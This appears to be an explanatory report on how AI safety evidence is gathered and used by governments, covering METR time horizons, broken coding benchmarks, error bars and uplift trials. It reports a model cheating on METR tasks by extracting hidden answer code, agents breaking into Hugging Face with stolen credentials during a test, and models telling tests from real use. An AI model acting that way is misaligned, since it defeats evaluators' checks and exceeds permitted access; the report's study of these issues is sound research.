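# Building reliable evidence on AI safety, and how governments plan with it under uncertainty

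## Why governments must plan for AI before the evidence is complete

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and code to operating a computer for a user. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI, and frontier developers are the companies that train it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

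Governments use this research when they decide which rules developers must follow, which studies to fund and which emergencies to prepare for. They must make many of those decisions before anyone knows how fast AI will progress or how dangerous it will be.

### What AI safety research studies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes using AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Malfunctions range from a chatbot giving false medical advice to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI, and include falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations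 and people losing the habit of thinking critically because they rely on AI.

The groups overlap. An AI agent (a system that can act in the world with little human oversight) might break into a computer network that nobody told it to attack, which would be a malfunction with the effects of a cyberattack.

Measuring these risks is a large part of the field's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July 2026, opens with risk assessment, which covers testing systems, tracing their downstream effects and judging the risk of loss of control. It then turns to specifying, building and verifying systems that people can trust.

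### What counts as evidence

Researchers learn about these risks in several ways, and each answers a somewhat different question.

The most common kind of evidence on AI safety is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A result like this shows what the model knows, but not what a person using the model would manage to do in a laboratory.

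To measure how much AI help improves people's performance on a task, researchers need trials with human participants. These trials, called uplift studies, usually compare a group that has the AI with a group that has only the internet. In a study of experienced programmers working on complex tasks, the participants believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19%.

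Incident records describe past harm or attempts at harm. In November 2025, for example, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

When there is nothing yet to test or record, evidence has to come from theory and expert judgement. Researchers reason about what a more capable system might do, build models of it, or ask informed people for probabilities. The answers can differ considerably. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting skills.

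People disagree about how much weight governments should give to evidence other than observed harm. In medicine, officials often insist on randomised trials. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that the science of AI is too immature for that standard, and that policymakers should also use simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. There is a good reason to use this wider range of evidence, because a government that counts only observed harm cannot act until people have been hurt. But a simulation depends on its builders' assumptions, and people who already favour a conclusion can pick the historical case that suits them.

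### The evidence dilemma

General-purpose AI changes quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures, which may then become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In cybersecurity, governments can make the mistake of restricting AI too early or too late. AI systems that find weaknesses in software help attackers break in, but they also help defenders fix those weaknesses first. A government that broadly restricts these systems on little evidence may deprive defenders of them. If it waits until the damage is clear, attackers will have had access to them in the meantime.

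Rules are even harder to time because AI spreads at different speeds in different fields, so a rule timed for hospitals would come late for software developers. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants were widely used by software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

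Bommasani and colleagues add that early choices by engineers and lawmakers can fix the path of a technology for decades, citing the early internet as an example. This is usually used as an argument for acting early, and it is a fair one. But it does not settle whether governments should act early, because an early mistake can also last for decades.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has since described the same problem with more stress on delay, warning that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it. The agreement between the two scientific bodies lends the concern some support, but they are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

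Governments usually have options between doing everything and doing nothing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend what they call evidence-generating policy, which means measures meant mainly to help officials learn more. For example, a government can require companies to report serious incidents long before it knows enough to forbid anything.

### Why the evidence is uneven

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than others. The evidence on cyber misuse is fairly strong. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the weaknesses the organisers planted in real software. Several developers have reported that criminals and state-linked groups use their models in cyberattacks.

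Even for cyberattacks, there is stronger evidence that attackers use AI than of how much difference it makes. One security company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the year before, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI made a limited contribution to the rise in data theft and ransomware, and that other factors probably mattered more. Recorded attacks may also have risen because defenders have become better at noticing them.

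Evidence on biological weapons is thinner. AI models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but trials of how much they help people have had mixed results. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they had small samples and used models that were soon surpassed. A more recent trial found substantial help. None of the trials directly measured whether AI helps people build biological weapons, because laws and treaties limit what researchers may try. Researchers instead use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Several developers faced the evidence dilemma in 2025, when their tests neither proved nor ruled out that new models could help a novice build a weapon. The companies released the models with extra safeguards.

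Evidence is thinnest for harms that depend on future systems, because nobody can record an incident involving a system that does not exist. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result harder to trust.

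Secrecy adds to the unevenness, because developers hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems. Some evidence that seems to be missing may therefore already exist inside companies.

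### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

It helps to separate three ways of not knowing, because they call for different kinds of planning.

Under risk, a person knows the odds. A player who needs a six to win a board game has one chance in six.

Under uncertainty, a person knows the possible outcomes but has to estimate the odds. Someone buying a used car knows it may break down within the year, and mechanics broadly agree on why cars break down, but no table lists the odds for that particular car.

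Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, what causes what, or how to value the outcomes. Parents choosing a school for a five-year-old face something similar. Nobody can list the jobs that will exist in twenty years, economists disagree about what will create or destroy them, and the parents may not agree on what makes a good working life.

If a £300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is £300,000 × 1/1,000, or £300 a year, which the owner can compare with the price of insurance. But if experts put the chance anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, the expected loss is between £30 and £6,000 a year, and the owner can't tell whether a £400 annual premium is expensive or cheap.

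AI progress to 2030 looks much more like the child's schooling than like the board game. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe four broad courses:

- progress stalls, and capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025;
- progress slows, and AI systems become useful assistants for well-defined tasks;
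- progress continues, and systems can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month;
- progress accelerates, and systems match or surpass people across cognitive work.

The authors found too little evidence to discount any of the four scenarios and assigned no probabilities to them. The experts they consulted had low confidence in their ability to predict. The authors' information ends in October 2025, and a plateau at that year's level has since become less plausible because the United Nations panel described progress in July 2026 as rapid and in some areas accelerating. A plateau at a higher level before 2030 remains possible.

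Experts also disagree about why AI models improve. For years, models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is a pattern in past data and could break. Some researchers think that today's systems work mostly by sophisticated memorisation, which would limit how far they can improve, but others dispute this. Even recent progress is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that training methods become between two and six times more efficient each year, which would mean a gain of between 4-fold and 36-fold over two years.

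As for the value of the outcomes, Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited. Feelings about AI are only a rough guide to people's values, but these results give little sign that the public agrees on what it wants from the technology.

Informed forecasters give very different probabilities on these questions, for reasons that existing data cannot settle, and a plan built on one group's number fails if the other group is right. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote their own five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for decisions "under deep uncertainty". Some trends are still partly predictable. Bengio and colleagues think, for example, that computing power for the largest models can keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 if investors keep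 paying for it. It is much less clear what that computing power will make possible.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Bengio and colleagues published their review on 3 February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. They wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an entire real-world cyberattack by itself. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acted without instructions and used stolen or compromised credentials, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio said that agents had autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks.

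The February statement was a fair summary of the evidence behind it, but an official who relied on it in August would have been badly misinformed. The breach happened during a test of hacking ability, so it shows that agents can do this but gives little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

Published figures also go out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. By July, the United Nations panel gave a range of four to seven months.

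In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report published the first of its shorter updates. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the report's writers in Transformer, explains that a single yearly report could not capture the pace of change. The UK's Government Office for Science has also revised its 2023 scenarios, and its *AI Scenarios 2030* gives the dramatic advance in capabilities since then as one of the reasons.

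### From a study to a decision

A finding goes through several steps before a government acts on it. Suppose a team runs a trial to find out whether a new model helps beginners carry out a difficult laboratory procedure. Independent researchers with no stake in the result check the method and perhaps repeat the work. If a developer ran the trial, officials will learn the result only if the developer discloses it. Reviewers then combine the finding with others, some of which will conflict with it. Planners ask what the combined evidence would mean if AI progress stalled, continued or accelerated, and which measures would work in each case. Finally, officials pass a rule, pay for better defences, or decide in advance what they will do if a particular warning sign appears.

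The chain can break at any of these points. A sound trial is of little use to a government if the company keeps the results private, and a careful plan is only as reliable as the test results it is based on. Each step also takes time. If the whole chain took fourteen months, and task lengths kept doubling at the rates the United Nations panel reports, AI systems could by then complete software tasks four to eleven times longer than those they could complete when the trial began.

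## What a test of an AI model can and cannot show

An evaluation produces a score, but officials usually have a broader question, such as whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. To answer it with a score, testers define the property they care about, choose tasks that require it, set the model up to do its best, run it, score its attempts and interpret the scores. A mistake at any step can leave them with a precise score that is poor evidence about that property.

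METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI, runs an evaluation that involves all of these steps. The evaluation estimates how long a software task an AI model can complete.

### Defining the property

"Ability at software work" is too vague to test directly, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, uses a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than the person would, so the figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work.

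Other properties, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", are harder to define. Testers have to choose among competing definitions and then find tasks that fit the one they chose. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A written driving test has high construct validity as a test of whether people know the rules of the road, but low validity as a test of whether they can park.

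A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Of these papers, 78% defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

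These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer judged each paper, and when a second reviewer checked 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its findings may not hold for the tests developers use to decide whether to release a model.

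People can draw too broad a conclusion from even a sound benchmark. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of that subject. But a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to answer the questions, so a high score is weaker evidence of general logical reasoning than of mathematical ability.

### Choosing the tasks

METR's original set had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. To find out how long the tasks take, METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of them, for a total of 2,529 hours.

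The tasks are a sample of the work people do, and may not be representative. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, because a computer has to score them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment. They also tested models on a few real jobs from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. A "two-hour task" is therefore best understood as one that would take a capable newcomer two hours.

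Results from one field may not carry over to another. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software (METR, 2026).

Testers often make the problem worse by using whatever material is at hand. Bean and colleagues found that about one in eight of the benchmarks they reviewed came entirely from readily available datasets. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

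### Getting the model to do its best

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages each step of its work on a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. This is part of elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and further training.

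Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. METR (2026) moved its tests to a different software system and reran five models on the same tasks. The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of the older GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, although the models had not changed. The fall in scores was statistically significant for both, and METR thinks they had worked slightly better with the old scaffold. It found no significant change in the other three models.

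A capability test gives better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A model that succeeds fairly can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with the testers' scaffold and budget. Someone with more time or a better scaffold may succeed with the same model a month later. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a government that treats a failed attempt as proof of inability may drop a precaution it needs.

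METR then runs each task six times independently, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. A model that reaches either limit gets the same score as one that can't do the task, so METR checks afterwards whether the limits were high enough.

### Scoring, and two benchmarks with broken tasks

A computer can score thousands of attempts cheaply and consistently. But if the scoring program has a fault, it repeats the fault in every run. OpenAI found many such faults in two popular tests of coding ability.

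SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the history of open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read. The model receives a description of each problem and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix. Tests that the model cannot see check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of progress.

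OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

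The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, which makes it about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no fair solution could pass those 82, a model could fairly score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which would leave very little room for the benchmark to measure further improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had seen test problems or their solutions during training, which is called contamination. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record score had risen in the previous six months.

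OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. Human engineers who looked at the same suspicious cases counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

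Some tests were so strict that they rejected correct work, which made models look worse than they were. Others made models look better because they checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, as the two counts imply, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the problems.

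OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks the industry uses. However, it criticised a benchmark it had helped create, and published examples that others can check.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model answers 400 out of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the likely size of that difference, which statisticians call the standard error (SE). When each answer is either right or wrong, the formula is

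SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. In this case the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

If a second model, tested separately, scores 83%, the gap between the two models is 3 points. The second score has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the second model may be no better than the first. Two equally good models would show a gap of 3 points or more over one time in five.

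Testers can reduce the noise by giving both models the same questions and comparing their scores on each one. If the models tend to do badly on the same questions, some of the noise cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the gap falls from 2.5 to 1.7 points, which is still slightly too large to rule out chance. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap, even on the favourable assumption that the models' answers to a given question do not vary.

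A model's answers to the same question usually vary, and testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more if the models answer each question once. With ten answers per question, it can detect a gap of 7.5 points. Repeating questions does not remove the noise that comes from the testers' choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of noise and recommends combining repeated answers with question-by-question comparison.

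Testers can also make the error bars too small:

- Some tests ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.
- Many testers use another AI model to judge the answers, and the scores then depend partly on which judge they picked and how they worded its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them on safety.
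- A tester who makes 20 comparisons between equally good models, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, adjusts for the number of comparisons.

Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even careful error bars cover only some kinds of error. If a benchmark rejects correct answers, adding more questions of the same kind will narrow the error bars around the wrong score.

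### Why a clean record does not prove safety

Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and one fair success may be enough. Safety researchers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when people push it to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between the two kinds of work. Test runs without a failure can put a likely upper limit on how often the failure happens, but they cannot show that it never happens.

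The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

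After 300 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

A popular model that handles 10 million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day without exceeding a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It might also never fail, and the test cannot distinguish between these cases. A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if the model were giving out bad recipes, but a disaster if it were giving out usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

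The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A tester might write 300 questions, reword each one 100 times and count 30,000 runs. But if a model handles one version of a question safely, it will probably handle most of the others safely too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question, with all its rewordings, as a single unit when estimating error. In the worst case, the 30,000 runs provide no more evidence than 300 would, and the limit is 1%.

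Faulty scoring weakens the limit further. If the scoring program catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Someone who wants a model to misbehave tries different approaches until one works, rather than picking requests at random. Models may also behave differently when they can tell a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence about real use than the calculation suggests.

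Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs is practically unlimited. He compares AI with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so engineers must also rely on analysis of the design. Navaie does not propose the same target for AI, which lacks the long accident records and well-understood types of failure that make such a target meaningful.

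### How a time horizon comes out of the scores

At the end of a METR evaluation, each task has a length in human working time and the model has a success rate on it. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth curve to this decline, using a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a post on its modelling assumptions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, and METR chooses h and β for each model to fit the curve as closely as possible to that model's results. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

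When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the original set of tasks, was a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 80% time horizon as just 27 minutes. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, so β is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Putting h and β back into the formula gives the predicted success rate for any length of task:

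| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

This curve is unusually flat. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% time horizon was only 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% one. An employer who needs reliable work should pay more attention to the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while an official worried about misuse may care more about the 50% horizon, because an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need every attempt to succeed.

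The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve is also unreliable at its ends. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula would give a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a reliable figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Judging by the audits of the coding benchmarks, building such a set of tasks would be difficult.

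Even the 50% figure is rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later revised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes using a larger set of 228 tasks, a small change given that interval. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on the larger set. METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

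In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Both Claude Opus 4.5 figures in the worked example predate the correction, which would probably bring them somewhat closer together.

The choice of curve can also cause an estimate to fall when a model's results improve. METR took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. The 80% time horizon almost doubled.

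These uncertainties matter less for comparisons over several years, a period in which time horizons have grown from seconds to hours. If METR's tasks are too easy or too hard, the error affects most models in the same direction, so METR is more confident in the overall trend than in the estimate for any one model.

### When the result depends on how testers treat cheating

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

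METR normally counts cheating as failure, but for this model it reported what would happen under other choices too:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizon estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. If a government applied a rule to models with time horizons above 40 hours, the rule would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method but would cover it under either of the other two.

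Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software skills it did not use, although finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is itself a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

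The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were especially fragile because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR did not regard any of the three figures for the model as robust.

METR judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on other evidence: the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review.

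## Evidence from trials with people and from real incidents

Even a sound test score only measures what a model did on the tasks its testers chose. Before the model's ability on those tasks leads to harm, a person usually has to ask it the right questions, recognise wrong answers, have the practical skill to follow the right ones, obtain materials and get past whoever is trying to stop them.

Some invented figures illustrate how much these barriers matter. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 30% chance of finding a workable plan, a 10% chance of being able to carry it out, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of avoiding detection. If each chance is conditional on success at the earlier steps, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000. If AI doubles the chance of finding a plan, the overall chance rises to 12 in 10,000. If it also doubles the chance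 of carrying the plan out, the overall chance rises to 24 in 10,000.

A test of knowledge is mostly relevant to the first step, and no test of a model can measure how many people will try to cause harm. The barriers also vary with the type of harm. For example, an AI agent can do much of the work of a cyberattack, so the attacker's skill matters less.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study covers more of these steps, because it measures what people achieve with AI help. The largest public one in a physical biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials but required skills relevant to biological misuse.

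An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. That outcome was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. The staff who judged the work did not know who had used AI. They lowered one pass mark after the trial, but before anyone revealed which results came from which group.

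In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (p = 0.759).

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The main result is based on only nine successes, five of them in the internet group. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The AI group would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, giving about ten successes, the trial would not have found a significant difference.

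Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, with success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. But the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the success rate they saw in the internet group.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

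Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all on a typical task.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes. Still, other results also favored the AI group. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had completed 21 of them. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that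 narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but poor evidence on whether it gave them modest help. A modest effect could still matter to a government, because if many people try, a 1.4-fold increase in a small chance of success could mean that more of them succeed.

The participants' records suggest some reasons why the models' strong test scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong details on one of the hardest tasks, and novices would have had difficulty noticing. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

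The trial also left out some real barriers, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a person with some training, or with software built for laboratory work, might have gained more from AI than these novices did.

The trial started in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, so even an official who read them that day was reading about models that developers had already replaced.

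### A trial that measured real donations

Researchers can get much clearer answers when the outcome is quick and harmless to measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four persuasion experiments supported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI and funds safety research. In the first three, people discussed a political issue by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and AI changed their opinions more than laypeople, elite debaters or professional canvassers did.

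The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group chatted about something unrelated to donating.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The estimate is this precise because more than 2,500 people in the AI and canvasser groups each supplied a donation figure, whereas the laboratory trial had only nine successes.

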